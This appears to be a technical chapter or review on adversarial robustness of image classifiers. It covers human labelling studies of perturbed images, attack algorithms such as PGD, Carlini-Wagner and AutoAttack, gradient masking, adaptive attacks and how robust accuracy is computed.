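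This definition was a response to the claim that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict, which is puzzling because people seem to manage both. In theory, the definition removes the conflict. If $g$ is as accurate as the data permit, then so is any classifier that minimises ordinary and adversarial error together. Under the standard rule, this holds only if no picture is within distance $\varepsilon$ of a picture of another class. Otherwise, putting enough weight on adversarial error produces a classifier that is less accurate than it could have been.

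In a small simulation, Suggala and colleagues drew points from two separate squares and gave 30% of them the wrong label, so no classifier could have an error below 30%. The best boundary lay at a distance of 1 from each square. Linear classifiers trained under the standard rule still had 30% error at perturbation budgets up to 1, but their error could rise at larger budgets.

This does not make adversarial training unnecessary, because the theorem concerns ideal classifiers with unlimited data. The same paper constructs a classifier whose ordinary error is within two percentage points of the best possible, but which fails on at least 95% of points under small perturbations that preserve the class. Suggala and colleagues also did not settle whether photographs have enough margin at the usual budgets. They relied on the user study by Sharif and colleagues, which suggested that CIFAR-10 lacks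 that margin at an L∞ size of about 0.1, roughly three times the standard 8/255.

### Changing the digit while the answer stays the same

The move from −0.25 to 0.05 produces an invariance-based adversarial example. The perturbation stays within the budget and the true class changes, but the classifier gives the same answer as before. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that training for robustness encourages this kind of mistake.

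Their argument starts from the smallest perturbation that turns $x$ into a picture of another class. If the budget is larger than that, the standard rule rewards a classifier for giving one answer throughout the budget, even though that answer must be wrong somewhere inside it. If the budget is smaller, the classifier may still flip on changes outside the budget that people would consider harmless. A better distance would avoid this dilemma only if it placed every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Anyone who had such a distance would already have solved the classification task, because they could keep one labelled picture per class and give each new picture the label of the nearest one.

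The experiment used MNIST, where classifiers had achieved robustness to large perturbations. For each test digit, a program searched the digits of other classes for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the test digit to look more like it. In the L0 version, the program grouped the pixels that differed between the two digits into clusters and tried changing only some of the clusters. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the perturbation limit.

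Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit's class as changed if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The table shows how often that happened for the digits the program altered. The other columns show how often three models gave the new label, counting only the digits that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is an earlier defence for MNIST.

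| Perturbation | Class changed for people | Undefended network | Adversarially trained (L∞, 0.3) | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Digits altered by hand changed class 26% of the time at 0.3, about as often as the automated ones, and 88% of the time at 0.4, far more often. The people labeled the unaltered digits reliably, all agreeing on 98 of the 100.

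In every row, the undefended network agreed with people more often than either defended model did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against growing L∞ budgets, and the larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the new label. A network trained at 0.2 already did worse than an undefended one on perturbations of 0.3 and above. Rotating and shifting digits during training helped, but networks trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

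The developers of one of the tested classifiers had proved that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under every L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. It agreed with people on 63% of those examples, and on only 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people now label differently.

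With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can lighten black pixels to 0.4 or darken white ones to 0.6. A classifier that rounded each pixel to black or white would ignore both changes, while a person would see a new grey stroke. Rounding wouldn't lower the classifier's accuracy on the MNIST test set, because few of the digits have faint strokes that matter. Some other features that survive large perturbations also help to classify MNIST digits, even though they don't determine which digit an image shows. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether a digit is an 8.

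The percentages at 0.3 are based on few images, since only about a fifth of the automated examples changed the class. The budgets are also very large, with 0.3 nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 standard. People also need to check the program's output. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that the algorithm from earlier work does not determine the new labels correctly, and uses human labels instead. It also recommends training on invariance-based and ordinary adversarial examples at the same time, since training on one kind after the other worked less well.

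For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give examples but no measured rates. In one example, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. The change is about six times the budget of 3.0 used in ImageNet benchmarks, so the example does not show that the class can change within that budget.

### People on the standard CIFAR-10 test

The best evidence at a standard budget comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. They also fitted curves to many training runs to predict how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. The predicted accuracy levelled off near 90%, however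 much computation was used, and the researchers wanted to know why.

Three members of the research team labelled each of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater. The three people averaged about 64% correct on the attacked images. If people would get the other 7,371 attacked images right, human accuracy for the whole test set is 90.46%, very close to the level where the curves flatten.

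Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label because the attack had put a recognisable bird or deer in an image labelled "cat" or "horse". The rest showed no clear object.

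This was a small study, and the raters were colleagues who knew the dataset and the purpose of the exercise. Nobody tested the assumption about the 7,371 other images. The raters did about 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, which means they also got more than one in ten of the clean versions wrong, so the attack does not explain all of their errors. The agreement between 90.46% and the curves may be partly luck. It also doesn't measure how well people resist attack, because the program searched only for perturbations that would fool the network, not the raters.

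Even so, bad labels explain only part of the gap in this study. The 727 invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures. In the other 72%, at least some raters could recognise the original class, and the network could not. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. On this evidence, a classifier that sees what people see could not score 100%, but a network that scores between 70% and 80% still makes many real errors.

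Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the benchmark. But they identified them by attacking one network, and attacking another may spoil different images, so people would have to check the images again for each new leading network.

### When an attack changes what people see

Whether a perturbation changes what people see depends on the network it was built against. In a larger crowd study, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using either an ordinary ImageNet network or an adversarially trained one. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal groups. Perturbations built against the ordinary network hardly affected their answers. At an L2 size of 30, perturbations built against a network adversarially trained at size 3.0 moved about 90% of answers away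 from the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

An ordinary network changes its answer in response to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Adversarial training removes many of those weaknesses, so the attack then has to alter features that people use too. The error in the standard rule should therefore grow as networks improve, which fits what Bartoldson and colleagues saw in the strongest network at the time. The crowd study used perturbations ten times the usual ImageNet budget, though, so we can infer little from its 90% figure about how often labels change at 3.0.

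The same kind of perturbation can also help people. In *L-WISE* (2024), pictures altered under the guidance of a robust network helped learners choose the correct category more often, for both moths and skin lesions. However, robust networks do not always agree with people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated pictures on which robust classifiers matched people only at about chance level.

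More recent checks mostly concern attacks without a norm budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) overlaid geometric patterns on photographs, and six participants still named the object correctly more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) had three annotators judge each of 5,400 attacked images, and over 99% of their choices named the original subject. The annotators picked from four options, including the attacker's target class, which makes it a fair test of whether the attack had changed the subject. Neither study repeats the CIFAR-10 check at 8/255 with more raters.

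Checking the label is also different from checking whether people notice the change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which participants judged whether photographs of birds had been altered, at L∞ sizes from 1/255 to 8/255. This tested whether the changes were visible, not which class people would assign to the bird. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) treats the two separately in its definition for attacks without a norm budget. The most common human label must stay the same, the classifier must contradict the human label of the changed picture, and people's ratings of how altered the picture looks may shift only by a set tolerance. The study's 346 participants rated how altered the pictures looked, and all six attacks produced pictures that looked altered.

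### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Even with the right label, a flip shows only whether the top class changed. A wrong answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as the 99.3% error in the panda example, and a right answer counts as a success for the model even if the attack has cut its confidence from 95% to 51%. This matters wherever an operator sends uncertain cases to a person, because low-confidence errors are then much easier to catch. Croce and colleagues found that robust models tend to be underconfident, so a cut-off chosen for an ordinary model would also send more of a robust model's correct answers to the person.

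Errors in the test labels distort the count in both directions. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", a classifier that answers "cat" is counted as wrong before the attack begins, while one that answers "dog" both before and during the attack is counted as robust.

Some pictures have more than one correct label. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and many of its photographs show several objects. An attacker can then claim a success by moving the classifier from one acceptable answer to another. To exclude such cases, Fazlija and colleagues require that the original picture have exactly one correct label and that the classifier give it. A success is then stronger evidence of an error, but the ambiguous pictures go untested.

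The flip also ignores how bad the mistake is. Confusing two breeds of terrier rarely matters, whereas a car that takes a stop sign for a speed limit may not stop. An evaluator can represent the difference with a cost $C(y, k)$ for answering $k$ when the correct label is $y$, and look for the most expensive mistake in the budget:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} C\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

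The standard rule is the special case in which every wrong answer costs 1. Adding costs afterwards to the results of an ordinary attack is not enough. AutoAttack, for instance, sets an image aside once one of its attacks has flipped the label, and the first wrong label it finds may be a harmless neighbour of the right one. The search itself has to look for the costly answer. (If one models the attack as a series of decisions, the same costs can serve as rewards.)

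A targeted attack counts as a success only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong label. The target can be a mistake that matters, such as labeling a stop sign "speed limit", and choosing one far from the true label avoids counting a switch between near-synonyms as an error. Testing every possible mistake this way takes a lot of computation, since each ImageNet picture has 999 wrong labels. Resistance to one target also doesn't show resistance to the others.

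A class hierarchy groups the labels, so that a mistake within a group counts as a minor error or none. Gaziv and colleagues used nine broad groups such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", mainly because they could not expect their participants to know ImageNet's 1,000 fine-grained classes. If the evaluator takes the group from the classifier's original label, grouping cannot lower accuracy under attack, because every flip between groups is also a flip between labels. The right grouping depends on the use, since a mushroom gatherer needs to tell apart species that a general photo album could safely merge.

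Neither approach accounts for a change in the true class. When 60% of people's answers match the attack's target class, many of the altered pictures look like that class to a person. A classifier that gives such a picture the target label is giving the same answer as the people looking at it, but the evaluator still records a successful attack.

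## How attacks search for an adversarial example

Once an evaluator has fixed a budget and a label rule, an attack has to find a perturbation that satisfies both. It can't try every candidate, so it needs a way to tell which changes bring a flip closer. The label can't guide the search because a tiny change to an image usually leaves the label as it was. The flip therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and no gradient on the decision boundary. Attacks instead use a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which changes smoothly with the image and tends to be high when the classifier's label is wrong.

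### Two problems

The two formulations from 2013 correspond to two kinds of attack. A fixed-budget attack, like that of Biggio and colleagues, raises the loss as far as it can within a given budget. A minimum-norm attack, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the label.

A fixed-budget attack tests the model at one value of $\varepsilon$, while a minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, which the evaluator can compare with any budget. If the search is weak, a fixed-budget attack misses label flips and a minimum-norm attack returns perturbations that are larger than necessary. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore describes an attack as setting an upper bound on robustness and a proof as setting a lower bound.

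### The linear case

For a linear classifier, both problems have exact solutions. Let $w^\top x + b$ be the amount by which the correct label's score leads a rival's. The label flips when the perturbation cancels this lead. If one ignores the edges of the valid pixel range, the most that a perturbation within the budget can take away is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} |w^\top\delta| = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

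The norm $\lVert w\rVert_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. For an L∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the example of the 3s and 7s. For an L2 budget, it is the Euclidean length of $w$, and the attacker changes each pixel value in proportion to its weight. For an L1 budget, it is the largest absolute weight, and the attacker changes only pixel values whose weights have that magnitude.

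Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, all of size 0.01. The table gives the largest shift at each standard budget and the smallest perturbation that would cancel a lead of 0.5.

| Budget | Dual norm of the weights | Largest shift | Needed to cancel a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 30.72 | 0.96 | 4.2/255 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| L1, 12 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 50 |

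Only the L∞ attacker can flip this picture's label within the standard budget, but the ranking of the attacks depends on how the weights are spread. If the same total weight is concentrated on 30 values, at 1.024 each, the L∞ shift is still 0.96, but the L2 shift rises to 2.8 and the L1 shift to 12.3, provided that a dozen of those values have room to move across the full range. Because an L∞ attack causes the same shift in both classifiers, training against it does not discourage concentrated weights. This may be partly why L∞-trained networks do so badly under L1 attack.

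### From one gradient step to many

Close to $x$, a deep network's loss is roughly linear in the perturbation $\delta$, with the form $L(\theta,x,y) + \nabla_x L^\top\delta$. The gradient-sign attack, which produced the panda example, treats this approximation as exact and uses the gradient where an attack on a linear model would use the weights. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

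On a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so a single long step can fail to find an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, letting the one-step attack use whatever $\varepsilon$ worked best for each image. The attack always succeeded when any wrong label was allowed. When the target label was chosen at random, it succeeded on 2% of images, while an attack that took many small steps along the gradient's sign succeeded on 99%. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, by Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), advise strongly against using the one-step attack for testing or training.

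Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack with many steps. In spite of its name, it climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For L∞, this moves every value up or down by $\alpha$. For L2, it follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$.
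3. If the result lies outside the budget or the valid pixel range, move it to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then restart from another random point. A flip from any start counts.

For L∞, steps 2 and 3 come to

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big[x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. It works on each value separately. If a value was 100 on the 8-bit scale and the budget is 8/255, it may range from 92 to 108. A step of 2 from 107 would reach 109, so the projection puts it back to 108.

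PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss, and restarting it from different points partly checks for this. Belyaeva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Madry's group ran PGD from many random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On adversarially trained networks, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that PGD reaches about as high a loss as a search of its kind can. It is weaker evidence that no higher peak exists, because every restart uses the same loss and gradients, so a fault in either affects them all.

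### Reading robustness from the attack's path

PGD produces a series of intermediate images, and some researchers have examined them for signs of robustness that the final score doesn't reflect. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026), Durgule tested whether such signs track robustness, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained one small network in three ways: on clean images only, on a mixture of clean images and PGD attacks at an L∞ budget of 0.1, and on the same kind of mixture at a budget of 0.2. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts.

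| Training | No attack | Attack at 0.1 | Attack at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attacks at 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Attacks at 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Durgule then recorded one path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, with an attack budget of 0.1. The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at 0.2 differ by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that the loss along the path doesn't reliably show how robust a model is.

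That comparison mixes perturbation budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two models' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are expected. Gradient direction is more informative. The gradients before and after the attack's first step had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The model trained at 0.1 had steadier gradients but was less robust, so steady gradients are a poor sign of robustness.

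Durgule found that the number of steps before the first flip separated the models best. But if an image's label never flips, the model still classifies it correctly under that attack, so this measure partly duplicates robust accuracy. It also does little to separate the two adversarially trained models at 0.1, because about 85% and 89% of the images they classify correctly don't flip in any of the three restarts.

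### The smallest flip

Carlini and Wagner built their attack for the minimum-norm problem. Gradient methods can't handle the condition $f(x+\delta)=t$ directly, so they replaced it with a function of the scores:

$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa=0$, this is the amount by which the best other label leads the target $t$, and it is zero once the target leads. A larger $\kappa$ asks for a more confident error. The attack then minimises

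$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,h(x+\delta).$$

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out the advantage of this objective over one that uses cross-entropy. The second term becomes zero once the label flips, so from then on the attack only shortens the perturbation. Cross-entropy would keep falling as confidence in the target class rose, so the attack would also keep increasing that confidence.

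The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image keeps its original class, and if it is too large, the first steps move too quickly towards the target and the final perturbation is larger than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbation grew as $c$ increased. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. To keep every pixel valid, they write each value of the changed image as $\tfrac12(\tanh u + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over $u$. They also start from several random points, no further from the original than the closest adversarial example found so far.

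They compared seven versions of the objective on MNIST. With random targets, the version above always succeeded, with an average L2 distance of 3.47. The cross-entropy version also always succeeded, but its perturbations were 25% longer. Applying the same margin formula to the softmax confidences instead of the scores cut the success rate to 44%. Near a correctly classified image the confidences hardly change, so the gradient is tiny, but it grows enormously toward the boundary. For one such objective, the average gradient rose from about one millionth at the original image to about 0.5 at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suits both.

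The perturbations this attack finds can be so small that rounding to whole 8-bit values undoes them, so Carlini and Wagner repair the rounded image by adjusting one pixel value at a time. In their L∞ tests on ImageNet, they could get any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

### AutoAttack

Each of these attacks has settings, and a researcher testing a new defence can easily leave them at values that favour the defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, which removes that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings.

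The first attack is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the iterations. If fewer than three quarters of recent updates raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. This lets the attack search widely within the budget before refining the result.

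The second is Auto-PGD with another surrogate, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct label's lead. The denominator cancels the scale of the scores, so multiplying them all by 100, which changes no label, leaves the loss unchanged too. AutoAttack uses a targeted version and aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.

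The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a target as flat near the current image and moves the image towards that boundary, again for nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Averaging the four scores instead would reward a model for defeating the weaker attacks. The table, from Croce and Hein's results, shows how much the scores can differ between attacks. It gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that four models still classified correctly under each attack, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Each model is named after the researchers who proposed the defence.

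| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Zhang and Wang | 90.0 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 | 60.6 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Every gradient attack measures nearly the same robust accuracy on the Madry model, which was adversarially trained with PGD. An evaluator who tested the Pang model with only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy, although another attack in the set flips the label of every image. On the Xiao model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found more than any of the other three attacks.

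Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the defence's paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it finds every flip. The RobustBench leaderboard gives each model's best known accuracy alongside its AutoAttack score, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

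### Too few steps, or the wrong loss

An attack that stops too early misses label flips, but adding steps doesn't always help. Croce and Hein found that the loss under PGD with a fixed step size soon levels off, whatever the size, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Changing the surrogate loss mattered more than adapting the step size. Over 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, lowered that to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the DLR loss.

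Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it depends only on the confidence in the correct label. With ten classes, the predicted label is certain to be right if that confidence is above one half (a loss below 0.69) and certain to be wrong if it is below one tenth (a loss above 2.30). Between those values, the loss doesn't determine whether the label is right. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines a surrogate as consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and cross-entropy doesn't meet that definition.

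*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of one image, both at 8/255. In the first, the network gives the correct label a probability of 30.3% and the strongest wrong label 20.2%, so the label is still right, and the cross-entropy loss is 1.196. In the second, the correct label gets 34.7% and a wrong one 57.5%, so the label flips, but the loss is lower, at 1.057. An attack that only maximises cross-entropy would select the first version because its loss is higher.

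Liu and colleagues looked for such cases in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. For the three networks they report in detail, PGD failed on 173 to 215 images that a comparison attack flipped, and PGD's failed versions had the higher loss on average. The first stage of their own attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), lowers the confidence in the correct label. Each later stage lowers the confidence in one of the other leading labels, starting with the second-highest and moving down, so that confidence gathers on a single wrong label. The attack then repeats the stages. Of the images that PGD had missed, SDM failed on only 16 to 20 per comparison.

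The table gives attack success rates, in percent, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for two copies of ResNet-34, a common convolutional network. One copy had ordinary adversarial training, and the other had MART, a variant that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Attack | Adversarial training | MART |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28 | 49.37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.28 | 53.70 |
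| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 |
| AutoAttack | 58.70 | 55.10 |

On the MART network, SDM's success rate is five percentage points higher than Auto-PGD's. Most of that gap probably comes from the surrogate, since the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also compares the correct label with other labels, beats Auto-PGD by more than four points on the same network. Across eight such tests, SDM's success rate averaged 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, but SDM used only 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by 0.41 points.

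SDM therefore looks more useful as a low-compute approximation to AutoAttack than as a much stronger attack. Its advantage also fades at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD did slightly better at 16/255 and above (92.93% against 92.63% at 16/255), although Liu and colleagues write that SDM ranks first at every budget. They acknowledge that they chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and they did so on some of the same datasets and defences used in the main results. A new kind of model may need different values.

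### Gradient masking

The largest errors in measured robustness come from models whose gradients mislead the attack. An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's confidences instead of on plain labels. During training, the softmax divides all scores by a constant, the temperature, which is set back to 1 when the network is in use. The defence had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner flipped the label of every image.

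Carlini and Wagner also found that defensive distillation had stopped earlier attacks by making the gradient vanish. Training at a temperature of 100 makes the network learn scores about 100 times larger. The absolute scores added up to 482 on average in the distilled network, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary one. At temperature 1, the softmax then gives the predicted label a confidence so close to one that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other confidences and the gradient to zero. Images near the decision boundary were as vulnerable as before, but the attack had no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by 100 inside the attack restores it. Similarly, one of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested had 79.7% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.2% against all four attacks in AutoAttack.

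Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each:

- A defence may contain an operation without a usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image before classification. The attacker runs the filter as normal on the way forward and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the way back. For a filter that barely changes the image, it is often enough to pretend on the way back that the filter does nothing.
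- A defence may change the image or the network at random, so that one gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- A defence may process the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

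"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested attacks designed to get around masked gradients on nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training. One of them, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a perturbation budget of 0.031, close to what its developers had claimed.

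Some results can't be right if the search is working, and Athalye and colleagues list five that should raise suspicion:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could ignore the extra information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class.
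- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds flips that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't bring more flips. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. If a measured score rises, the attack has missed flips at the larger budget.

The Xiao model in the AutoAttack table shows the second sign, since Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.3%. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, so a model that passes all five checks can still have misleading gradients.

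### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. In 2017 hardly any papers on defences included one, but by 2020 nearly all did. To test whether the newer defences were therefore sound, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They reduced the accuracy of every one well below its published figure, in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence.

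The attacks that broke these defences needed no new techniques. They were consistently simpler than the attacks in the original papers, and most were close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had added terms to the loss that made it harder to optimise, or had chosen a loss whose maximum wasn't a successful attack. Several had combined their idea with adversarial training but got less robustness than adversarial training alone gives, because they trained against too weak an attack.

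The Xiao model was among the thirteen. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Its developers designed it so that a slight change to the image alters which outputs are kept, which makes the scores change abruptly and the gradient a poor guide to the scores a short distance away.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, since none of their strategies would have broken all thirteen defences. A high AutoAttack score therefore shows only that its four fixed attacks failed, and a defence can hinder those four without being robust. A low score is still conclusive, because anyone can check the label flips it is based on.

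In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), Habibi, Ziu and colleagues built a network whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. It classified 76.63% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255 without adversarial training. Because of the randomness, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 draws. They also looked for signs of gradient masking using Square Attack, examples transferred from another network, and PGD with 10 to 100 steps and five restarts.

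These are sensible checks, but apart from the averaging they are general-purpose attacks, and none exploits how the oscillators work. Robustness also falls sharply when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two, even though accuracy on clean images rises. Given how the thirteen earlier defences fared, the robustness figure should be tested with an attack aimed at the oscillators before anyone relies on it.

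## Robust accuracy: the score at one fixed budget

The 76.63% that Habibi and colleagues measured for their oscillator network is a robust accuracy, the score by which most papers compare defences. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the ideal score at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\big\{i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every allowed } \delta\big\}.$$

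The allowed perturbations include $\delta = 0$, which leaves the image unchanged, so an image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can check every $\delta$, so the usual substitute is to run several strong attacks and count an image as robust if they all fail (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). Every robust image passes this test, but so does any image whose flips the attacks missed. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on $R(\varepsilon)$ for the same images, and further attacks can lower it but never raise it. The Xiao model's developers claimed 52.4%, AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40%, mostly because of a Square Attack run with 30 restarts.

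The score can also be too low by human judgement, because the standard rule counts a changed label as a failure even when the attack has changed what the picture shows.

### Counting a thousand images

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and attacks flip 270 of those 900.

- Robust accuracy is 630 out of 1,000, or 63%.
- Error under attack is 37%, made up of the 100 images that were wrong from the start and the 270 flips.
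- Attack success rate is 270 out of 900, or 30%, if one counts only the images that the classifier first got right.

The last definition is the one that Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use. A paper that divides by all 1,000 images would report 27%, or 37% if it also counts the initial mistakes as successes. With the first definition, the three quantities fit together:

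$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

One of Jung and Szyller's models has a clean accuracy of 84.22% and an attack success rate of 41.31%, which gives the robust accuracy they report, 49.43%.

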